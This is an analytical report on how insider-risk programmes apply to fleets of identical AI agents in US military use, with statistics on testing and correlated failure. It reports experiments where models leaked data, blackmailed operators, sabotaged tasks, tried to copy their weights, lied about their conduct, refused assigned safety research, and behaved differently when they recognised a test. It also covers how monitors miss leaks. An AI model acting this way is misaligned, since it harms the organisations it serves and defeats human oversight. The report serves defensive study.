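# Fleets of identical AI agents and mixed human workforces in insider-risk models

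## How insider-risk programmes treat people, and what a fleet of AI copies is

Insider risk is the risk that someone with authorised access to an organisation, such as an employee or a contractor, uses that access to harm it. Organisations manage it through personnel security, which means checking people before trusting them, limiting what each of them can reach, and monitoring them afterwards. The practice grew out of human cases. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, sold counterintelligence secrets to Moscow. Terry Childs, a network engineer, refused to hand the city of San Francisco control of parts of its network. Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), copied classified files and gave them to journalists. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a policy memorandum on AI agents as a newer kind of insider, lists all three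 among its precedents.

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks by itself, such as opening files, running commands and sending messages, with each step depending on the result of the last. The US military has begun to give such agents access to networks once reserved for vetted staff. An organisation can run thousands of agents on one model. Because they share that model's tendencies, a situation that leads one agent to do harm may lead many to do so on the same day. Security practitioners and AI researchers disagree about how much this changes insider risk. Some hold that existing insider-risk methods will work with small adjustments. Others argue that thousands of copies amount to a single risk, and still others that circumstances make copies behave more differently than their common origin would suggest.

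### Who counts as an insider

The National Insider Threat Task Force, which sets standards for US federal programmes, defines an insider as "any person with authorized access to an organization's resources", as quoted in *Insider Threat Mitigation*. These resources include people, buildings, equipment, networks and information. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), widens the definition to anyone who "has or had" access or knowledge, so it covers a former employee or a repair technician with a badge. Since May 2023, the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) has similarly defined an insider as any person who has, or previously had, authorised access to the organisation's resources or knowledge of them.

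All of these bodies include insiders who mean no harm. The 2015 US national-security glossary, which NIST's *insider threat* entry reproduces, covers insiders who use their access "wittingly or unwittingly" to damage the security of the United States, and CISA uses the same phrase. CISA divides the unintentional cases into negligent and accidental ones. A negligent insider knows the rule and ignores it, for instance by letting a stranger follow them through a secure door. An accidental insider makes a mistake, such as sending a sensitive document to a mistyped address.

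The terms "insider risk" and "insider threat" are sometimes confused. NPSA defines insider risk as the likelihood of harm from an insider's action or inaction, together with its impact, and an insider threat as an insider, or group of insiders, who intends to cause harm or is likely to cause it. American usage is looser. The U.S. Department of Commerce defines "insider risk" in nearly the same words that the 2015 glossary uses for "insider threat".

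All of these definitions assume that an insider is a person. Pistillo and colleagues point out that most official frameworks refer to "a person" or to "personnel", because their drafters had only humans to consider. An AI agent that holds credentials and can reach files meets every other part of the definition. Extended to include AI agents, the definition of an insider becomes a person or AI agent with authorised access who can use it to harm the organisation, intentionally or not. CISA has not made this change. It revised its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide in September 2026, for the first time since 2020, but according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), the new material covers AI that outsiders use to deceive employees and leaves out AI systems as a source of insider risk.

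### A programme from hiring to removal

In RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* (2025), Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer divide insider-risk measures into pre-trust measures, which an organisation applies before giving someone access, and in-trust measures, which it applies afterwards. "Foundations" such as governance and risk management support both.

Vetting is the main pre-trust measure. The first aim listed in *Reducing Insider Risk*, guidance from NPSA's predecessor CPNI, is to reduce the risk of recruiting staff who are likely to present a security concern. In the United States, an investigator gathers the applicant's history and an adjudicator weighs it against a common set of guidelines covering matters such as foreign ties, debts, drinking and criminal conduct. The file describes one applicant, and the resulting clearance applies only to that person.

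A clearance sets the highest level of classified information a person may see. Within that level, the need-to-know principle restricts staff to the information their work requires, so a logistics officer with a top-secret clearance is not entitled to the names of informants abroad. In practice, this means role-based access to sites, zones within sites and IT systems, which NPSA's *Preventing Insider Acts* recommends. These restrictions limit the damage any one insider can do, but do little to make misconduct less likely.

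People change after they join, so vetting continues. US agencies used to reinvestigate clearance holders every five or ten years. Under a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0, they now run continuous automated checks on criminal, financial and other records, so an arrest or a sudden debt raises an alert within days.

Agencies also monitor user activity on all classified government networks, which Pistillo and colleagues include among the established measures. There are too many logs for people to read, so analysts commonly compare each worker with a peer-group baseline, the normal behaviour of people who do similar work. If the staff of one office download 40 files a day on average, with a standard deviation of 20, someone who downloads 200 is (200 − 40) / 20 = 8 standard deviations above the average, and the software flags the account. If the whole office downloads 200 files because a new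 operation has begun, the average rises too and the software flags nobody. This is usually an advantage with human staff because it spares investigators a false alarm, but it becomes a weakness when many workers can go wrong together.

Colleagues notice things that software misses. NPSA's "It's OK to say" campaign urges staff who see something worrying to tell a supervisor, a security guard or a confidential hotline, or to speak to the individual directly if that is safe. This approach works only if someone who is not part of the problem notices it.

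Two further controls apply to individual tasks. Separation of duties splits a process between people, so that the official who orders equipment cannot also approve the payment. The two-person rule is stricter and requires two authorised people to take part in a sensitive action. For work on nuclear weapons, the US military also requires each of the two to be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. After Snowden's disclosures in 2013, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that the agency would bring in a two-person rule for its system administrators, who until then could copy large amounts of data alone.

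In the last step, the organisation intervenes to reduce the risk from what CISA's *Managing Insider Threats* calls "a person of concern". A team assesses whether that person has the interest, motive and ability to carry out a harmful act, and recommends ways to monitor and manage the danger. Help with a personal problem may be enough. In more serious cases the organisation withdraws access, dismisses the employee or calls the police. A bitter dismissal can itself provoke an attack, so CISA's revised guide adds advice on adverse separations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. Once the person leaves, their intention to do harm leaves with them, but switching off one misbehaving copy of a model achieves less because the same model keeps running everywhere else.

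### Three assumptions about the people inside

These controls are based on the beliefs that human insiders are rare, independent of one another, and driven by personal motives. Officials have put some of this in writing, but the rest can only be inferred from how the controls work.

Staff training material says most plainly that insider threats are rare. DISA's *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2024 Insider Threat*, a course from the US Defense Information Systems Agency, says that "the vast majority of people are loyal and patriotic" before it warns about the remainder. Other official texts instead stress how widely the risk extends. USALearning's *FAQs*, also written for US government staff, warn that "Anyone can be at risk of becoming a threat", and NPSA explains its definitions by saying that insider risk comes from everyone inside the organisation.

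These statements can be reconciled. Anyone might become a threat, but very few people are one at any given moment. Malice is also far rarer than carelessness. SecureWorld cites industry research in which 77 per cent of organisations had lost data through insiders in the previous 18 months, and one of the security chiefs it interviewed attributed most such losses to routine negligence. The programmes depend on deliberate betrayal being uncommon enough to handle case by case. A team that assesses one person of concern at a time can handle a few cases a year, but not a thousand in an afternoon.

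The independence assumption is that one insider's misconduct does not make another's more likely. The definitions from CISA and NPSA do not state this assumption, and both bodies allow for insiders who act together. NPSA's definition of insider threat includes a "group of insiders". CISA has a category of "collusive threats", in which one or more insiders work with an outsider, often a criminal who has recruited them, to commit fraud, theft or espionage. Colluders have to find one another, communicate and usually share a reward, so investigators can look for meetings, messages and payments. CISA's typology has no category for another kind of dependence, in which insiders who never communicate do the same harmful thing because they react to events in the same way.

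The controls depend on independence more than the definitions do. Suppose 1 in 1,000 staff would abuse a power protected by the two-person rule if they could. If the organisation pairs people at random and their misconduct is independent, the chance that both members of a pair would go along is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. If the second person is corrupt whenever the first is, the chance stays at one in a thousand and the second person adds no protection. Real pairs of colleagues fall somewhere between, and the rule is still worth having if the second person will usually object. Coworker reporting also relies on colleagues usually objecting, and peer-group baselines rely on a related assumption that the peers are behaving normally while the insider is not.

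CISA describes intentional threats as actions "for personal benefit or to act on a personal grievance", and gives the example of employees who want to "get even" after missing a promotion or a bonus. The DISA course cites a report on known US spies, which found that 80 per cent had shown behaviour of security concern, 25 per cent had been through a life crisis, and 70 per cent had volunteered. The high share of volunteers fits the picture of a person who turns to spying for private reasons, while the 25 per cent figure suggests that those reasons are often less dramatic than a crisis.

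The assumption about motive has limits even for people. It covers only intentional cases, since an employee who mistypes an address has no motive to find. CISA's list of harms also includes terrorism, whose goal it describes as promoting "a political or social objective". Several employees could share such an objective, and no record of debts or missed promotions would reveal it. Still, most of what a vetting officer examines, such as debts, foreign relatives and disciplinary history, is useful because it varies between applicants.

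### What copies share, and where they differ

A language model is a file of numbers called weights, many billions of them in a large model. The developer sets the weights by training the model, which means running a program that adjusts them repeatedly until the model's output fits a huge body of text and, in later stages, the developer's idea of good conduct. The weights then stay fixed in ordinary use. A data centre loads the file onto its chips and feeds it text, and the same file can serve one user or a million. Each separate run, with its own instructions, task and history, is a copy. All the copies of one model that an organisation runs make up its fleet.

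Copies therefore share everything that training put into the weights, including undiscovered flaws. A deployer usually also gives every copy the same system prompt, a standing set of instructions placed before every task, and the same tools, such as a search function, a mail account or a command line. Two copies that do the same job in the same department may have identical weights, instructions and permissions.

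Copies differ in their tasks and histories. One may be summarising a maintenance log while another drafts a contract. A copy's history is the text it has received and produced since its task began, together with any notes the software stores for it between sessions. This history can strongly affect what the copy does, because it is part of the input from which the model computes its next step. Copies can also diverge by chance. At each step the model produces a list of probabilities for the next word or part of a word, and in most deployments the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two copies with the same input can therefore produce different text within a sentence, and a small difference can grow because each copy then works from its own earlier output.

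For these reasons it helps to describe a model's disposition, its tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation, as a rate. Suppose a model finds evidence of a crime in the files it is processing, and in 2 per cent of runs it mails the files to a journalist. A fleet of 1,000 copies in that situation would produce about 20 leaks. That number depends on the weights and instructions the copies share, while chance determines which copies leak. A trigger is a situation or input that raises the rate of harmful action. If a phrase in a document raised the rate of leaking from 2 to 60 per cent, and every copy received the document, about 600 would leak. These figures are invented, and experiments are needed to find out how far real copies follow this pattern.

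No human workforce closely resembles a fleet of AI copies. Colleagues may share training and a commander, but each had a separate upbringing, and no one can change all their characters overnight. AI developers routinely make this kind of change to models. When a developer releases a new version, the data centre loads a new file of weights, and every copy then runs on it. Test results from the old version describe a model that the organisation no longer uses. The update can correct a fault in every copy at once, or it can introduce a new one. A change to a shared system prompt spreads just as fast, but it alters the copies' instructions rather than their weights.

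Fleets can be less uniform than this, because organisations often run several models or several versions of one. Staff can also write their own instructions for an agent, and a developer can train a model further on a customer's data. Pistillo and colleagues mention reports that a developer has done this with US defence data. A model trained further in this way has its own weights and so counts as a different model, but all its copies are identical.

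### The scale of military use

The largest known deployment of this kind is GenAI.mil, a portal that gives US service members, civilian defence staff and contractors access to commercial AI models. Officials estimate that about 80,000 people in the defence department used generative AI before the portal opened in December 2025. It passed one million unique users in two months, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), and the June memorandum by Pistillo and colleagues gives a total of over 1.3 million.

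The newer figures do not quite agree. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reports that the defence official James Mazol told a conference on September 22, 2026, that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal, about half a million of them nearly every day. A day later the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, spoke of up to 2 million people a week, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, and *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) puts the number slightly higher in its headline. A week's users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever used the service. Mazol's number was most likely old, since *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Stanley gave the same 1.7 million around the end of June.

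The number of users is a poor guide to the number of agents, and there are fewer public figures for agents. According to Harper, staff had created 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil by April 2026. Pistillo and colleagues report that such agents are authorised to work at Impact Level 5, the tier for the department's most sensitive unclassified data. Each agent is probably a saved set of instructions, and many copies of it, or none, may be running at a given moment. The agents run on far fewer underlying models. Harper names three model families on the portal, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT, and says the announcement that Grok and ChatGPT had joined came in August. If that is right, most of the 100,000 agents counted in April ran on Gemini models.

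Models have also reached classified networks. In May the department signed agreements with eight companies to deploy AI there, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. Edwards lists OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among those with systems at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the classified tiers. Mazol said in September that the department would spread frontier models across its secret and top-secret networks and into special access programmes, its most closely held projects. The classification pilot, which Deputy Secretary Feinberg ordered on October 5, shows how reliance on AI could become concentrated in one system. Hundreds of officials now have authority to make original decisions about what is secret. If the pilot succeeds, an AI-aided system will become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for all those decisions.

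The Army has gone furthest in treating agents as staff. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) describes how, since April, Army Cyber Command has been building what its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, calls an "agent workforce" to secure, defend and attack networks. It has mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents. Human operators check the agents' work daily and retrain them where necessary, and all of the work still has a human in the loop. "We're treating each one of these agents just like a human operator", Eubank said. According to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*, he said in October that none of the agents had yet strayed.

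## The view that existing methods carry over and that identical copies are easier to vet

Lieutenant General Eubank's practice of treating each agent like a human operator has supporters outside the Army. They hold that an organisation that can vet, restrict and watch its staff already knows most of what it needs to know about AI agents. Some add that a fleet is easier to vet because its copies are identical, so the results of testing one apply to all of them.

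### Agents as another kind of staff

Pistillo and colleagues draw the sharpest comparison, concluding that the insider risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from personnel. Models on government networks already have an insider's access, and in experiments models have shown early forms of insider misconduct, such as leaking information to outsiders, blackmailing the people who run them, sabotaging tasks and trying to copy their own weights elsewhere. Some have also lied about their conduct or covertly used a restricted tool, which would help an insider avoid detection.

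The claim is about the potential harm to the organisation. A leaked list of informants does the same damage whether an embittered analyst or a model leaked it, so an agency can act on the risk without deciding whether a model can have a motive. The authors accept that misbehaviour in a contrived experiment does not prove that a model will misbehave at work. They suggest that models may for now pose a higher risk than staff, because agencies run insider-risk programmes for staff but not for models.

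They propose adapting those programmes. Agencies would test each model adversarially, by trying to provoke misconduct in the circumstances where they plan to use it. They would then monitor it continuously, block harmful actions promptly, and add controls that limit the damage from a model that gets past both the tests and the monitoring. They would also decide beforehand which behaviours disqualify a model from access. The authors want agencies to keep reassessing a model's reliability for as long as they use it, rather than only when they buy it, and Trusted Workforce 2.0 applies the same idea to people.

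Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer had made a similar case a year earlier. Martin once ran NPSA's predecessor, and Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. In their RUSI commentary, they say that their definition of an insider as someone who betrays trust applies equally well to an AI system. In a longer paper, *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), they go through the familiar measures and look for the nearest AI equivalent of each. They admit that none of the usual pre-employment checks has a direct one.

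| Measure for an employee | Nearest equivalent that Martin and Mercer propose |
|---|---|
| CV and qualifications | The model card, a document on the model's purpose and test results, together with benchmark scores |
| Criminal record | A register of wrongdoing by AI systems, which a public body could keep |
| Nationality | Where the developer designed and trained the system |
| Debts and suspicious associates | The training data, and the values that later training instilled |
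| Psychological assessment | Research on the "personality" of models, with patchy results so far |
| Monitoring and reports from colleagues | Behaviour analytics, and models from other vendors that check the system's output |

Some of these equivalents are better than others. A model card usually comes from the company selling the model, just as a CV comes from the applicant, and an employer has to verify both. The row on personality is weaker, because instructions shape a model's output so heavily that Martin and Mercer call the concept "somewhat dubious". They also acknowledge that many personnel-security practices have only a limited basis in evidence even for people.

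Some practitioners go further and see no need for a separate programme. SC Media's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) attributes this position to Phil Venables, a former security chief at Goldman Sachs and Google Cloud. The column is by the head of a security company that hosted Venables at its conference booth. In this view, an investigator should ask what each account on the network does and whether anyone should care, regardless of who or what holds it.

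Trellix, a cybersecurity vendor, commissioned a survey of 600 security chiefs in August and September 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة جديدة*. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* reports that 78 per cent of them now include AI agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk. At 95 per cent of the companies, an AI agent or other autonomous system was linked to an insider incident in the previous 12 months.

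The 95 per cent figure deserves caution because Trellix sells protection against such incidents. The figure also counts any link, however minor, and 587 of the 600 companies had an insider incident of some kind. The respondents' breakdown of incidents by cause is more informative. On average, they attributed 43 per cent to careless people, 29 per cent to deliberate abuse by people and 28 per cent to AI or autonomous systems. The survey shows how companies classify agents but does not establish that the old methods work on them. More than half of the respondents had not yet implemented an insider-risk strategy, and 68 per cent said their policies did not address AI risks very well.

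### What identical copies make easier

Martin and Mercer also write that language models suit testing better than people do, because they are "endlessly patient" and an organisation can run a great many automated tests very quickly. Redwood Research works on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Its essay *What's worse, spies or schemers?* compares human spies in an AI company with "schemers", models that secretly pursue aims of their own. If the company catches one spy, the others may still escape notice, but catching a schemer even once "might help you enormously", because researchers can then run follow-up experiments on the same model.

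Redwood also expects sting operations to work better on models than on employees. A tester can give a copy an apparent chance to steal a file, record what it does, erase its memory and repeat the test with one detail changed. An employee who recognizes the first sting will be on guard against the second and may warn colleagues.

Suppose an agency wants to know whether its records clerks would release a restricted file to a caller who claims to work for a minister. It can stage the call once or twice for a human clerk, but it learns little about the others in the office. If the clerks are copies of a model, the agency can stage the request 10,000 times overnight under different pretexts. The rate at which the file is released applies to every copy that has the same weights and instructions and does the same kind of work. If one pretext succeeds, the agency knows that the whole fleet is vulnerable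 to it and doesn't need to find out which individuals are gullible. It can then correct every copy at once and, if the change makes matters worse, restore the previous version, which it could not do with human clerks.

The value of such experiments was already in dispute in late 2023, when Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argued in an essay that "AI is easy to control". It drew detailed replies, including Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). Another reply, *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, grants that researchers can run experiments on a model but denies that this will expose every problem in advance. It argues that if a system is capable enough and its goals differ enough from those of its makers, testers will not be able to make it mistake a simulation for the real world. Nobody has shown that the models now in military use meet those conditions,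 but the objection challenges an assumption that the argument from sameness depends on, that a copy under test behaves like a copy at work.

Mass testing results also stop being valid when the developer replaces the weights. Martin and Mercer warn that new risks can develop in a deployed system if an upgrade doesn't receive the same scrutiny as the original, so the agency has to repeat all 10,000 trials after each upgrade.

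### How much a clean record shows

Suppose the agency does run 10,000 trials, drawn at random from the work it expects its agents to do, and finds no misconduct in any of them. Let p be the true rate of misconduct per task. The chance of 10,000 clean trials in a row is then (1 − p)^10,000. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003

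After 10,000 clean trials, the upper limit on the true failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. If the rate were any higher, a clean record would turn up less than one time in 20. Statisticians estimate this limit by dividing 3 by the number of clean trials.

At a rate of 3 in 10,000, the upper bound, an agent that carries out 20 tasks a day would commit one act of misconduct about every 170 days, which is fairly reassuring. A fleet that carries out a million tasks a day would commit 300 acts of misconduct daily at the same rate. Because the bound is a ceiling, the true figure may be much lower, or zero, but the agency cannot tell from its test record whether to expect none a day or 300. To lower the ceiling to one a day, it would need about 3 million clean trials. That is feasible for short questions with automatic marking, but much harder for tasks that take an agent an hour and leave a long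 transcript that someone has to check.

The calculation also assumes that the testers notice every failure. If they notice half, the ceiling doubles to 6 in 10,000. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) faced this problem when testing whether models would sabotage research, as described in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, a UK AI Security Institute report. They used a second model to read the transcripts and flag suspicious ones. People reviewed a sample of the flagged transcripts, and all were false alarms. The team had no confirmed case of sabotage to calibrate against and found this automatic marker hard to tune, so its rate of missed cases is unknown.

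A more serious limit is that the bound holds only for the mix of situations in the trials. If 100 of the 10,000 trials involved an agent that comes across evidence of a crime, the ceiling for that situation is 3 in 100, not 3 in 10,000. If no trial involved it, there is no ceiling. Large fleets also meet rare situations often. A situation that arises once in a million tasks would come up about once a day in this fleet, but 10,000 random trials have only a 1 per cent chance of including it.

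In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. To forecast risk at the larger scale, they measured the probability that each query would produce a bad answer, rather than recording only whether it had. They often did this by reading the probability of a particular harmful answer directly from the model. A query that looks safe in one run may still have a 1 in 500 chance of producing a bad answer. The largest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries rises, so the team fitted a line to the ten largest and extended it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk in 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological requests came within a factor of ten of the true value.

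With a method like this, an agency could learn more from a clean record than the simple bound allows, and focus its testing on the queries that came closest to failure. But the method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. It can forecast rare failures only within the range of situations the testers sampled, so it would miss a trigger outside that range.

### When a model recognises a test

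Tests can also mislead if a model behaves differently because it is being tested. Testers have to simulate an office, a colleague or a secret network, and simulations contain clues, such as a suspiciously convenient tool or an implausible email. Researchers call it evaluation awareness when a model recognizes such clues. The closest human parallel is an employee who works carefully when an inspector is present.

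Souly and colleagues measured how often models mention that they might be in a test. They built a simulated coding assistant inside an AI company and asked four models from 2025 to help with safety research that the models could sabotage. They found no sabotage, although two of the models often openly refused the work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5 per cent of cases, and in 36.3 per cent when it reasoned step by step first. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7 and 17.1 per cent.

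The team also asked the models to tell simulated sessions from logs of real use. On ordinary coding tasks the best model was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models did better on the sabotage scenarios. So testers can make the surroundings realistic, but a task that offers an opening for serious misconduct looks suspicious in itself. Souly and colleagues argue that this does not necessarily invalidate a test. If the same task would arouse the same suspicion in real use, the model's conduct in the test is still a fair guide to its conduct there. An agent on a classified network might well treat an unguarded file as bait, whether or not it was. Souly and colleagues also warn that a model inclined to sabotage might hold back until it is confident of escaping detection, or "await some other trigger", and their tests would then miss it.

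Counting how often a model mentions a test probably understates how often it detects one. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared the internal activity of six models with public weights after the words "You are talking to a real user" and after "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They used the difference to score how test-like benchmark questions and real conversations were. In every model, at the layer where the score worked best, a random benchmark question scored as more test-like than a random real conversation over 70 per cent of the time. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested. The internal score poorly predicted which answers would contain one.

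Benchmark questions differ from everyday conversations in subject and style, which may explain part of that result. Heidari and colleagues did not examine whether the models behaved worse when they detected no test, but they mention that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked on being in a test so often that the results would have been unreliable.

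It is less clear how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises an experiment by Abdelnabi and Salem, who strengthened or weakened test awareness inside several models. The size and direction of the resulting change in safety-relevant behaviour varied between models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did something similar with Claude Opus 4.6. Passages from its test report, reproduced in *Claude Opus 4.6*, describe "modest increases" in some kinds of misaligned behaviour when researchers suppressed the awareness, mainly a greater readiness to go along with harmful instructions. Effects on other tests were limited. Anthropic also offers an innocent explanation for the awareness, that checking for a test may be part of how the model detects attempts at misuse, and may happen in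 real use too. Its report on the later Claude Opus 4.8 mentions "concerning hints" of evaluation awareness, again with what seemed to be modest effects.

Mass testing would still be worth doing if recognising a test had only a modest effect on a model's behaviour. If recognition halves the rate of misconduct in a test, the ceiling on the misconduct rate after 10,000 clean trials rises from 3 to 6 in 10,000, and the agency can allow for that. But if a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test and badly otherwise, clean trials give no evidence of how it behaves at work, however many there are. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) formalises this problem and shows that any consistent difference between test and real conditions, even in the phrasing of prompts, is enough to let a model behave differently in the two. The difference in behaviour may come from poor training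 or from something closer to strategy, and the tests cannot distinguish between these causes. The paper proves that such a model is possible but doesn't indicate how likely one is, and experiments so far have found much milder effects.

### Monitoring as the answer to untested situations

Pistillo and colleagues combine testing with continuous monitoring, which is meant to catch what testing misses. Monitoring covers situations as they arise, so nobody has to anticipate them.

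Models are in some ways much easier to watch than people. Redwood points out that employees go home, use the internet in private and can meet a foreign handler in a park. An agent acts only within the system, so its operator can log everything it reads and writes, and can keep copies in different departments from exchanging information. In the Trellix survey, 46 per cent of respondents named privacy, legal and compliance limits as a barrier to detecting insiders, more than named any other barrier. Most such rules exist to protect people, so they should hinder detection less when the insider is software.

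Redwood notes, however, that models perform far more actions than people do, which makes a few harmful ones harder to spot. Martin and Mercer go further and expect AI insiders to be harder to find than human ones, since they can absorb more information about how organisations detect misconduct.

Pistillo and colleagues give no figures for how much misconduct monitoring would catch, or how soon. Security chiefs in the Trellix survey estimated that detecting an insider incident takes about seven hours and responding takes another eight. A fleet that handles a million tasks a day completes 625,000 in those 15 hours. At the ceiling of 3 harmful acts in 10,000 tasks, it would commit almost 190 before anyone had dealt with the first. The survey estimates cover incidents of every kind, most of them caused by people, so a system that blocks an agent's actions automatically could be far quicker.

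Speed matters less than which harmful actions the monitor misses. If it stops 99 of every 100 at random, it reduces 300 a day to 3. But if it recognises bulk downloads and not secrets leaked one line at a time in routine summaries, it may stop none of those leaks. Copies of one model are likely to go wrong in similar ways, so an action that gets past the monitor in one office will probably get past it in the others.

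### One agent compared with one employee

The case for applying existing methods to a single agent is strong. An agent with credentials can do the same kind of damage as a human insider, and restricting its access limits that damage just as it does for a clerk. Its operator can also measure how it behaves in chosen situations far more precisely than a vetting officer can measure how a person behaves. These points hold whether or not the agent is internally like a human.

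However, the comparison is nearly always between one agent and one employee. Pistillo and colleagues describe AI models as insiders but don't discuss what happens if many copies of one model misbehave together. Martin and Mercer wrote in early 2025 that AI systems generally interact with their users and not with one another. They mention teams of agents as an exception, and Army Cyber Command now plans such a team.

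An average failure rate cannot fill this gap because it does not show whether failures happen together. A fleet that commits 300 harmful acts a day might spread them evenly across its departments, where investigators could handle them as separate incidents. It might also commit none for 99 days and 30,000 on the hundredth, after some event that reached every copy. The average is the same, but 10,000 trials run before that event would most likely find no harmful acts. Redwood lists advantages of testing models but also recognizes this danger. Even a tenth of a company's employees are very unlikely to be spies, so a randomly chosen colleague is a reasonable check on a suspect, but the copies of a scheming model "might be all colluding".

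An agency can easily correct every copy of a model at once, but suspending the model also stops every copy, whereas suspending an analyst stops only one person's work. Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to revoke a model's authority promptly when it shows disqualifying behaviour. Unless an agency has an approved replacement ready, it must either leave the work undone or keep running a model it has just declared unfit.

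## The view that thousands of copies amount to one shared risk

The more often copies of an agent misbehave together, the more an average failure rate can mislead an agency. In 2026 two Federal Reserve researchers, and separately a group of insurers and AI specialists, warned that agents built on one model may fail at the same time because of what they share. Engineers had already developed this reasoning, which takes only a few lines of algebra, for nuclear power stations and for software that has to keep working when part of it fails.

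### From one copy to two

Let θ (theta) be the probability that a copy misbehaves in a given year. Every copy runs on the same weights, so the simplest assumption is that θ is the same for all of them. Nobody knows θ beforehand, so let p be the average of its possible values, each weighted by how likely it is.

For any fixed value of θ, only luck decides which copies misbehave, so the chance that two particular copies both do so is θ × θ. An analyst who doesn't know θ has to average θ² over its possible values, which mathematicians write as E[θ²]. The average of a square exceeds the square of the average by the variance, Var(θ), which measures how far θ might stray from p:

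P(both misbehave) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

The independence assumption gives only p². The variance is the extra risk that comes from sharing a rate nobody knows.

A fleet might have a 99 per cent chance that θ is zero this year and a 1 per cent chance that it is 1 in 10. The average is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misbehaving. If two copies were independent, the chance that both misbehaved would be 1 in 1,000,000. In this fleet it is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

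Variance is awkward to compare between fleets, so statisticians divide it by p(1 − p), the largest variance that a probability with average p can have. The result is the correlation between copies, ρ (rho):

ρ = Var(θ) / p(1 − p), so P(both misbehave) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

When ρ is 0, θ is certain and the copies are independent. When ρ is 1, θ is either 0 or 1, so all the copies misbehave or none does. In the fleet just described, ρ is about 0.1.

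A human workforce can have the same spread of characters without this problem. If 1 employee in 100 has a 1 in 10 chance of misconduct and the rest have none, the average is again 1 in 1,000. But each employee's character is independent of the others', so the chance that two people picked at random both misbehave is still 1 in a million. The fleet is more dangerous because a single draw determines the character of all its members. Real employees may not be fully independent, since they share employers, grievances and news.

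### Unknown dispositions and shared triggers

An agency may be unsure of θ because it doesn't know the model's disposition. Or it may know the disposition well but not know whether something will trigger harmful behavior across the fleet this year. The algebra is the same in both cases, but the remedies differ.

Nuclear engineers call the correlation that comes from ignorance "state-of-knowledge correlation" (SOKC). *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification* (Choi, 2017) attributes it to the possibility that estimates for identical components come from the same data. An engineer who estimates how often one pump fails uses the same estimate for every pump of that type. If the true rate is double the estimate, it is double for all of them, and two pumps will fail together four times as often as the engineer calculated. Guidance from EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry,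 covers the problem.

Uncertainty about future failures may be greater for a language model than for a pump. Such uncertainty "can be extreme" in systems that may contain unknown design errors, such as software, according to *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand* (2014). An undiscovered flaw in a model's weights is such an error.

The agency has to choose its controls before it learns θ. If θ turns out to be high, every pair of copies that guards a sensitive action will be weaker at the same time. This is true even though the agency's ignorance doesn't cause copies to misbehave together, since each copy acts independently of the others once θ is fixed.

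Shared triggers produce correlation even when everyone knows the disposition. Software engineers met this problem when they had several teams write the same program separately to protect against bugs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that if some inputs are harder to handle than others, versions that process the same input cannot fail independently. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains that a system built from such versions is less reliable on average than independence would suggest, and that the gap grows as difficulty varies more. The formula for a pair is the one above, with θ as the probability of failure on a given input. Copies of one model also share their weights, whereas those programs were written by different people.

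A trigger adds to the correlation only if it reaches many copies at the same time. Suppose that a model leaks files one time in ten when it finds evidence of a crime, and that 1 copy in 100 finds such evidence each year in its own work. Each copy then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking a year, and the leaks are independent. If the evidence instead appears once a century in a bulletin that every copy reads, the average rate is unchanged but ρ rises to about 0.1. The model's disposition is the same in both cases, so the correlation depends on how an organisation distributes information and tasks as well as on the model.

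Ignorance and triggers can also act together. Writing d for the model's true disposition, the total variance splits into two parts:

Var(θ) = Var(E[θ | d]) + E[Var(θ | d)]

The first term is uncertainty about the model's average rate, which an agency can reduce by learning more about d. The second is the year-to-year variation that remains even when the agency knows d perfectly.

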